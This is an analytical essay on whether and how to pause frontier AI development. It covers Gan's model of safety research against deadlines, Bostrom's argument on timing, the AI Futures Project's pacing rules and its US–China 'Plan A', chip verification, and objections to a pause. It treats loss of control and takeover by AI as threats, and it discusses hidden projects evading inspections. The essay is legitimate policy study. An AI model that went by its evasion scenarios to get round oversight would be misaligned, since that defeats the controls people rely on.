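If productivity is lower than that, the developer can't keep both promises, because it can't produce the knowledge in time, whatever order it works in. Extra compute provides limited help. Gan assumes that multiplying the safety budget by 20 makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

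Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation puts all the compute into safety and leaves none for building the models.

### Learning first, developing afterwards

Gan also describes a policy that would work at a productivity of 0.69. For the first year, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and builds nothing stronger. Its compute quadruples during that year, so the original development path, which would have needed half of the compute at the start, now needs only an eighth. The developer then follows that path a year late and uses the remaining compute for safety research. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

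If research is as productive as Gan assumes, this policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance, and the full-speed risk would be higher than 75%. The year of waiting adds little danger because the first model is far safer than the last. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the final three months.

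Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates they would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two years. The five-year figure looks small because most of the value comes late, when models are better and compute is more plentiful. A company with no customers for 30 months might also struggle to pay for that compute, but the estimate is based on the assumption that the growth continues.

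In a version that sacrifices less value, the developer learns for seven and a half months, then gives 21% of its compute to development, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The risk is again about 8%, but only if safety research is fully as productive as Gan assumes. If it is any less productive, the hazard would exceed the ceiling before the end.

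Gan also gives a formula for the value of one more month of waiting, for a developer that afterwards resumes the same path at the same pace:

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting.

At the start, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A one-month delay would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The value falls as development proceeds and becomes negative after about 16 months, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the hazard remains.

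This favours an early pause, but many people who want to slow AI would rather pause later, when more capable models could help with safety research. Gan calculates that starting immediately is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of early safety knowledge also becomes useless as models improve, the best time to start a year's pause moves to just after month nine, but waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

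The loss of early knowledge matters more for whether the policy works at all. If half of that knowledge is lost, learning first works only if research is more productive than Gan assumes. Yudkowsky's worry that methods tested on weak systems will fail on strong ones is therefore also an objection to Gan's policy.

### The judgements behind the numbers

Gan says his numbers aren't measurements. The main ones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting organisation. The project offered the 18 months of development and the 75% risk at full speed "for the sake of example". The 12-month deadline is based on its separate estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

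Changing one input at a time, while keeping the assumed productivity and everything else the same, shows which of them matter:

| Scenario | Minimum learning time (months) | Time available (months) | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's figures | 17.2 | 30 | 0.57 |
| Six months' delay allowed | 17.2 | 24 | 0.72 |
| Two years' delay allowed | 17.2 | 42 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling half as high | 20.1 | 30 | 0.67 |
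| Full-speed risk of 10%, same ceiling | 6.2 | 30 | 0.21 |

Halving the permitted hazard requires only one more halving, which takes about three months. For somebody who puts the full-speed risk at 10%, within the range of the survey of AI researchers, safety research can be much less productive and still meet the same ceiling. But that person might also want a lower ceiling. Gan shows that if the ceiling falls in proportion to the full-speed risk, the productivity needed doesn't change.

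The assumed productivity of safety research is the weakest input. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to achieve it. Because his model starts from a guess that a year's delay would greatly reduce the risk, it can't be evidence for that claim.

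Suppose the project had guessed 60% instead of 40%. With the model refitted to that figure, a month of research removes only about 3.6% of later hazard, and the minimum learning time rises to about 31.5 months. Only 30 months are available, so this fairly modest change in one guess would leave the regulator unable to promise both the ceiling and the deadline.

Safety research has measurably reduced particular kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody knows how to convert those results into a monthly fall in the hazard of losing control. A funder could narrow this uncertainty by paying for repeated measurements of how much each method helps and how much of its benefit carries over to the next, stronger model. Evidence that productivity is very unlikely to be below 0.69 would make Gan's policy much easier to defend.

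### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the American government to pace frontier companies:

| Option | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for when the pause ends |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and 25% goes to safety research | Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart |
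| Older models for AI research | Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company may create at most, say, a 1% existential risk per month | The limit depends on assessors' judgement |

It proposes starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, as a stopgap. Either the compute minimums or the rule about older models would come next. Its ideal is the risk limit, which would let a company keep advancing whenever the company had good evidence that this was safe, and would give it a reason to choose safer designs even if they were less efficient.

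The project would require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code, to stop them from passing off capability work as safety research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would pay for the work and share the benefit with every competitor. This requirement could make the research less useful, though, because companies would avoid experimenting on their best unpublished methods. The project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

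A limit of 1% a month is extremely loose by aviation standards, as the project acknowledges. Three companies that each stayed exactly at the limit would create a total risk of about 40% over 17 months and 59% over 30. A monthly limit therefore provides little protection unless it also tightens over time or comes with a limit on total risk.

These options also differ in what happens if safety research is less productive than expected. Under the compute minimums or the older-models rule, each level of capability arrives on a predictable date, but nobody knows how dangerous it will be. A risk limit controls the danger, but the length of the delay then depends on how quickly the research progresses, which is uncertain. In Gan's scenario, staying within the limit takes 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is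 a quarter as productive.

Gan compared the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to use a year of delay. The compute minimums lowered the probability of catastrophe under all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of the rule about older models ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. That rule can raise the probability because it slows development most near the end, so developers spend longer running their most dangerous models. A funder who doubts that safety research will be very productive should therefore prefer rules that put a lot of compute into that research early.

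### How much time is left

The AI Futures Project was confident in August that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time of the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

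The main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

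Their forecasts have moved a lot in both directions, so it would be unwise to build a plan around one of them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's estimate also rests on data that Anthropic hasn't published and on the company's own measure of capability, as Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

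Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, not whether that automation would quickly lead to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence later usually argue that this step also depends on things like collecting data in fields outside AI research. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not,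 but that any plan should allow for both possibilities.

The value of a delay depends as much on the time between automated research and superintelligence as on the starting date. Gan assumes this time is 18 months. If it is only nine months, a year's delay leaves 21 months for learning, and the productivity needed rises from 0.57 to 0.82. If a data-collection bottleneck stretches it to 36 months, the productivity needed falls to 0.36. Starting research and preparations for pacing early helps in both cases, and helps most if the time is short.

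### The case for accepting some risk

The only harms of delay considered so far are the danger of running existing models and the loss of AI services. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds the deaths of people waiting for medicine that superintelligence might have produced. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. People already face death from ageing and disease, so choosing not to build it isn't safe either.

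His argument counts only people who are alive now. In its simplest form, *L*₀ is the number of years they can expect to live without superintelligence, *L*₁ is the number with it if all goes well, and *P* is the chance that it kills everyone. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *P*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or equivalently *P* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at about 40 years and *L*₁ at 1,400 years, roughly how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy then rises as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

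That number depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence would only double people's remaining years to 80, the limit is 50%. If life expectancy rises to 1,400 years but people value each year 3% less than the one before, the limit is about 44%. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out how the benefits are shared, and gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one.

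It also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most advocates of delay want to build it later and more safely. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives overall if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The AI Futures Project guesses that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 35 points. If that catastrophe killed everyone, the expected number of survivors would be about 2 billion without the delay and about 4.8 billion with it.

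Longer delays need a rule for when to stop waiting. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety progress, and a simple calculation shows its effect. Suppose people die at a constant rate *m* until superintelligence arrives, and the risk of building it falls at a rate *g* as research continues. To maximise life expectancy, people should wait until the risk drops below

(*m* − 1/*L*₁) / (*m* + *g*).

With *m* = 1/40 a year and *L*₁ = 1,400 years, the results are:

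| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Build once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If safety research achieves nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if it works very quickly, a few years are enough. The longest delays make sense when the danger is great and research progress is slow or moderate. The calculation assumes a constant annual death rate of one in 40, which overstates how many people die in the first few years and so biases the result against waiting.

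A fall from 75% to 40% in a year is close to the fastest row in the table. Someone who accepted both that estimate and Bostrom's decision to count only existing people would want to wait more than four years, far longer than the one year the AI Futures Project thinks America could spare if it acted alone. Bostrom's argument therefore counts strongly against a permanent halt or a delay that nobody uses for safety work, but only weakly against a short, productive delay. Under many of his assumptions, he favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

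#### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out. If a trillion people could live in the future, a year's 60 million deaths would equal the expected loss of life from only about 0.006 percentage points of extinction risk. Counting future lives this way, even slow safety progress would justify waiting much longer. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this perspective but set it aside because the paper was already so long.

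People disagree about whether preventing a possible person from existing harms anyone, but either way, people alive today often care about the future for its own sake. Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that life expectancy doesn't capture this. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse concern for existing people as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing.

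#### Consent

A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. A company or government that built one would be choosing for eight billion people, most of whom had never been asked. Delay also imposes a choice, since someone with a fatal illness might prefer to take the risk but can't take it alone. Neither policy can have everyone's consent, so the decision needs to be made through a process that people on both sides would regard as legitimate, rather than inside a private company.

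The benefits and risks of waiting also fall on different people. A healthy 20-year-old would probably survive a ten-year delay and gain from the lower risk, but many 85-year-olds would die before it ended. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay. That conclusion depends on who counts as worst off, because a child who died in a catastrophe at five would have had a far shorter life than the 85-year-old.

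The people making the decision may also accept more risk than the public would. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks. Better safety techniques might then fail to lower the total risk, because a developer who had been waiting for the danger to fall could decide to go ahead.

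## Judging whether a pause could be agreed and enforced

A delay lowers the risk only if nobody builds the dangerous system in the meantime. To judge a proposal for a pause, we need to know what it would stop, who would have to agree to it and how they would detect cheating. We also need to know how development would resume, which many proposals barely mention.

### What people have proposed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Seven months later, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* reported that the pause had not happened.

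Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wanted governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. He also thought nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban.

In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence alone. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

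In July 2026 thousands of AI company employees made a more modest request. In a letter quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is especially strong, since a country can want the ability to stop before deciding whether to stop.

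When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also promised to let independent examiners work inside Anthropic, with permanent access to all its systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with him that a slowdown was needed.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

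| Proposal | What it restricts | When it starts | How long it lasts | When development resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At once | At least six months | After the pause, under shared safety rules |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs | At once | Indefinitely | No set condition |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence only | At once | Indefinitely | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
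| Employees' letter, 2026 | Pace of automated AI development | Once the tools exist | Left to governments | No full stop, so no restart |
| Amodei, 2026 | Pace of capability gains | At once | As long as risk prevention lags behind | No full stop, so no restart |
| Plan A, 2026 | Use of nearly all AI chips | With a US–China deal in the late 2020s | Until about 2040 | In steps, as both governments raise a shared limit |

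A narrow ban is easier to accept but harder to define, because nobody knows exactly when training will produce a superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would therefore also ban activities that bring superintelligence materially closer. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks developers to stop working on AI that rapidly improves itself but continue work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This distinction is also hard to enforce, since an AI that writes good software for customers can also write software for AI research.

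The condition for ending a pause can be too loose or too strict. A six-month pause ends on a set date whether or not anything has become safer. A ban that ends only with scientific consensus could last for decades if a sizeable minority stayed unconvinced. Carlsmith objects to very high fixed standards, such as a formal proof of safety, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people wait. He would keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks.

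### How Plan A would work

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be better off joining even if the other cheats as much as it can. The main steps are:

1. **Control new chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check where the chips go.
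2. **Find the existing chips.** Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. **Move them to licensed sites.** Each country lets the other's auditors into its data centres, where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready.
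4. **Set a shared limit on capability.** Companies keep training and selling models below the limit. Both countries raise it by the same amount at the same time, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
5. **Stop at the level of the best human experts.** In the mid-2030s both countries hold the limit there. They use these systems, inside heavily guarded data centres, to work on alignment.
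6. **Go further only when alignment is secure.** The project guesses this could be around 2040. Aligned AI would then get the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes this as a pause of a couple of years, but the inspections and the shared limit would have to last more than a decade. Even with these controls, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

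#### Who would approve the next step

In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. Companies have to publish their research, so experts around the world notice. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. American regulators want to ban it, because they test models before release and a model that keeps learning could pick up new abilities afterwards. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also covers the United States. In general, a practice in the scenario becomes illegal everywhere if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

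A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this leaves out a way to settle disputes, which is what international agreements are for. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has procedures to keep the stronger country from simply winning. One of the scenario's authors replied that publishing research and letting nations argue case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas. That may be true once the deal exists, but the critic is right that the gap makes it harder to sign, because officials would know what they were putting at risk without knowing how anyone would settle a disagreement.

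One simple rule would require both countries to approve any new system. That would stop a reckless majority from pushing one through, but either country could block a safe and useful system to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

#### What would happen to a cheat

Auditors might discover a breach at a data centre or chip factory, or notice that chips were missing. The final sanction in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction". The data centres would be vulnerable enough for each country to destroy the other's chips, but a country that did so would lose its own.

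The critic points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. No equivalent signal would show that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had. A country could also use the threat of destroying chips for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain from the destruction of both sides' chips. These are serious problems, because such a drastic sanction is hard to use against a small violation. A workable deal would need milder penalties, such as cutting off a country's supply of new chips for six months.

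Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They put the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would work properly for an average of about seven of its first ten years. That time could be very valuable if researchers used it well.

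Friedman mainly objects that a scenario can't test a policy by assuming the political change the policy depends on. He is right that the story doesn't make the deal more likely, but it is useful for showing what governments would need in advance, such as a register of chips and working monitoring equipment. Alexander defends it by arguing that governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plausible plan is already available.

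### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

Advanced AI has a narrower supply chain than almost any other dangerous technology. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Chipmakers also depend on extremely expensive machines from a few suppliers, especially ASML in the Netherlands.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections that could start immediately. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed, though each country would have to let them in. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic, which can differ between training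 a model and serving customers. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work on their own machines. If an operator claimed that its chips were used overnight to answer customers' questions, inspectors could repeat a sample and check that the answers and computing time matched.

Article VI of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could go on making chips for much longer. For small data centres, which are harder to find than large ones, Article V relies on each government to gather its own country's chips, with international observers watching.

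#### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developer has stopped, a hidden project with a share *s* of its compute catches up after

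log₂(1/*s*) × halving time.

| Hidden project's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5% | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 7.1 years | 10.1 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | 11.1 years |

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This estimate doesn't cover how long the project would need to catch up with a paused leader. If the paused models were already dangerous, catching up would be enough to create a danger, and it would take ten years only if algorithms improved at about two fifths of their recent speed. The hidden project could also move faster, because 1.5% of a country's chips could be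 far more than 1.5% of what its leading company uses for training.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow under a deal, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new ideas. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Plan A also includes measures to slow this research. However, AI systems that do research could speed it up.

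Another participant wanted to ban researchers from sharing advances, as governments do with some weapons research. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. A third participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, as the proposed ban would require, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret. Publishing everything carries a similar risk, since a hidden project could use the new ideas too.

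Direct checks on research are possible but intrusive. *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including those that used to do AI research. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce limits on research fairly well within its own borders, but being confident that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

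Governments could instead keep lowering the amount of compute anyone may use without inspection. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 1,600 after four years to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to visit universities and small companies. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He is far more doubtful about a pause lasting decades.

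### Stopping is easier than restarting

Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting", and approving another step once it is safe enough "green-lighting". A country can do both at home fairly easily. A company that wants to build a stronger model gives a regulator its evidence that this is safe enough, and the regulator's staff examine it and keep the company's secrets. The regulator doesn't need to own any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

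Approval is much harder between rivals. Suppose an American company has a new model whose safety depends on a secret training method. Chinese inspectors wouldn't need to learn the method to confirm that the company's chips were switched off. But they would have to study it to judge whether the model was safe, and the United States would assume that the Chinese government then knew it too. If China had a hidden project, it could use the method straight away, so checking one model's safety could shorten the time before an unapproved model caught up.

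The two countries could remove the problem by sharing all their methods, which is roughly what Plan A proposes. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would help people find out which methods were frightening and stop using them. But the country in the lead would lose any advantage its algorithms gave it, and its security services would probably resist. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with verification. For example, both countries could inspect an AI evaluator, seal it in a guarded computer with the secret method, and let it report only whether the model passed. Both would have to trust the evaluator, which brings back part of the alignment problem.

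A pure halt avoids all this at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would last until developers could proceed safely. But Carlsmith expects some projects to evade any halt, so deciding what to approve could become urgent within a few years. He would prefer a permanent system for judging each new level of capability separately. The system could also relax its standards if unapproved projects were catching up, because refusing a fairly safe model makes less sense when a more dangerous one will soon be built anyway.

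### Objections to a pause

#### Rivals would catch up

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies stopped, their competitors would catch up and companies would take more risks. He thinks a company needs a comfortable lead before it can take precautions. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his essay, though he says his views are independent. US House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, makes a similar argument about countries. He wants guardrails but doesn't want America to lose its edge over China.

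These are good objections to stopping alone. A law that bound every American company would resolve most of Decker's objections, and a verified deal with China would resolve much of Johnson's. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would address only Decker's. It would ban building more AI computing power in the United States and related exports, but China could keep building with its own chips.

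Even a joint deal would require the leading country to make sacrifices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that under its proposal America would give up its technological lead and inspections might leak sensitive information, but says racing is more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks supporters of a pause have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off, since permanent domination by an authoritarian state would also be terrible.

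China might also refuse. The AI Futures Project expects it to accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The critic who asked whether Plan A was really a deal puts America's lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. A confident country might not think it needed such an intrusive agreement. One of the scenario's authors accepted that this would weaken China's motive for a deal but said it would strengthen America's. The deal therefore depends on whichever country is ahead fearing superintelligence more than it wants to win.

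#### Progress would resume in a jump

If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they could make several years' progress at once when the pause ends. Safety researchers would then lose the chance to test their methods on gradually stronger models.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the stock of compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and algorithms improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. After a two-year pause on training alone, developers would have 16 times as much compute and algorithms 8 times as efficient, so their next model could use the equivalent of 128 times as much compute. If the pause also froze the stock of chips and halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the next model could use the equivalent of about 3 times as much.

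Governments can also restart gradually, as Plan A does by raising its limit in steps. But that works only if the deal ends as planned. If it collapses, nobody controls the restart, and Plan A would have allowed a great many new chips by then. One contributor to the scenario suggests restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve slowly, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years. This would sacrifice much of the rapid economic growth that makes Plan A attractive, but a collapse would be less dangerous.

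#### Power would become concentrated

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power when a plan combines all development in one project or relies on one country using AI to dominate the others militarily. He worries less about national regulators, which can say no to a company without controlling its models.

Plan A keeps many competing companies, but its monitoring could expose people's private lives. According to the critic, the scenario limits how much computing can serve consumers at each of three levels of privacy. Full privacy means that companies keep no record of people's conversations. The limit is the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) with full privacy, 100 million with a partial guarantee and 100 billion with none. If companies used all of that capacity, 99.9% of it would have no privacy guarantee, at a time when people would be using AI for almost everything.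 The critic also finds nothing to stop countries from dropping the privacy rules, though the scenario has elaborate ways to stop them from leaving the deal.

One author replied that the plan could still work with much more private use. He also argued that without a deal, fewer companies and countries would have the best AI, and the public would know less about how they trained it. The comparison is fair because a race could also end with one company or government in control. Another participant answered that governments able to carry out Plan A could do so without its privacy protections, and would have every reason to. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. The original agreement would need to include such protections, since governments would have little reason to add them later.

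#### A pause might never end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little investment. By this account, AI progress has only two basic causes, which are rising investment and the steady improvement of chips. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the market, so once it disappears, it may be very hard to revive. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive will eventually die.

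Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers discussed above, had taken the opposite view nearly three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk of a pause lasting an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

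wolajacy has a plausible argument for a slow restart but a much weaker one for no restart. If the value for money of chips doubled every two years, it would make up for a tenfold fall in investment in about seven years. AI research also recovered from the funding collapses of the 1970s and late 1980s. Laws can last longer than a bad market, however. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades with no sign of changing their minds. AI differs in being useful to almost every industry and army, so the pressure to lift a ban would be much stronger.

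Suppose we accept that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. If *p* is the chance of extinction without a pause and *q* is the chance with a pause that ends, a pause is still worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below

(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Highest acceptable chance that the pause is permanent |
|---|---|---|
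| 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 75% | 40% | 58% |

Someone who thinks the danger is small should therefore take wolajacy's worry seriously, but someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project about the risk has much less reason to. It is also hard to believe both that a pause would collapse quickly and that it would probably last forever. Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project have fairly detailed agreements in mind, and they mainly fear a collapse.

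### One treaty that held and one that failed

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. New START replaced it in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, watched each other's bases by satellite and sent inspectors. Alexander notes that this arrangement lasted for decades, until Russia suspended it in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine. New START expired in 2026.

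The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme at many sites for years. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after scientists defected. A laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, whereas a missile silo is large and has few other uses.

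Big data centres are more like missile silos and research on algorithms is more like biology, so limits on large collections of chips have a more encouraging precedent than a ban on research. But a little cheating was tolerable under START, because a few dozen hidden missiles wouldn't have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. One hidden AI project could matter far more. START also ended even though its inspections had worked well, because showing each side that the other is complying doesn't necessarily give either a reason to stay in the treaty.

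Free Beacon, which opposes a pause, points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when it took effect, and four more have since acquired the bomb. Free Beacon argues that American military protection did more than the treaty to persuade allies not to build their own. That may be right, but four is far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. The same record for AI would be reassuring if the main danger were terrorism or accidents, since fewer dangerous projects would mean less risk, but disastrous if any one of the four could build a superintelligence that killed everyone.

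### What the two governments have said

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable, showing that it could block an AI model. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira said the government had acted for bad reasons and handled the ban like a "clown show", but he was pleased because nobody could now claim that such action was unimaginable. The precedent is limited, because banning one model doesn't stop a company from training a stronger one, and the ban involved no agreement with China.

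Free Beacon reports that concern about cyberattacks also moved President Trump from a hands-off policy towards limiting the release of some models that summer. But he still described AI as a contest, saying on 10 September that America would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win, and he has said AI will do more good than harm. The White House accord that companies signed later that month is nonbinding. In November, according to Common Dreams, Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, while members who supported a pause were still trying to persuade their colleagues.

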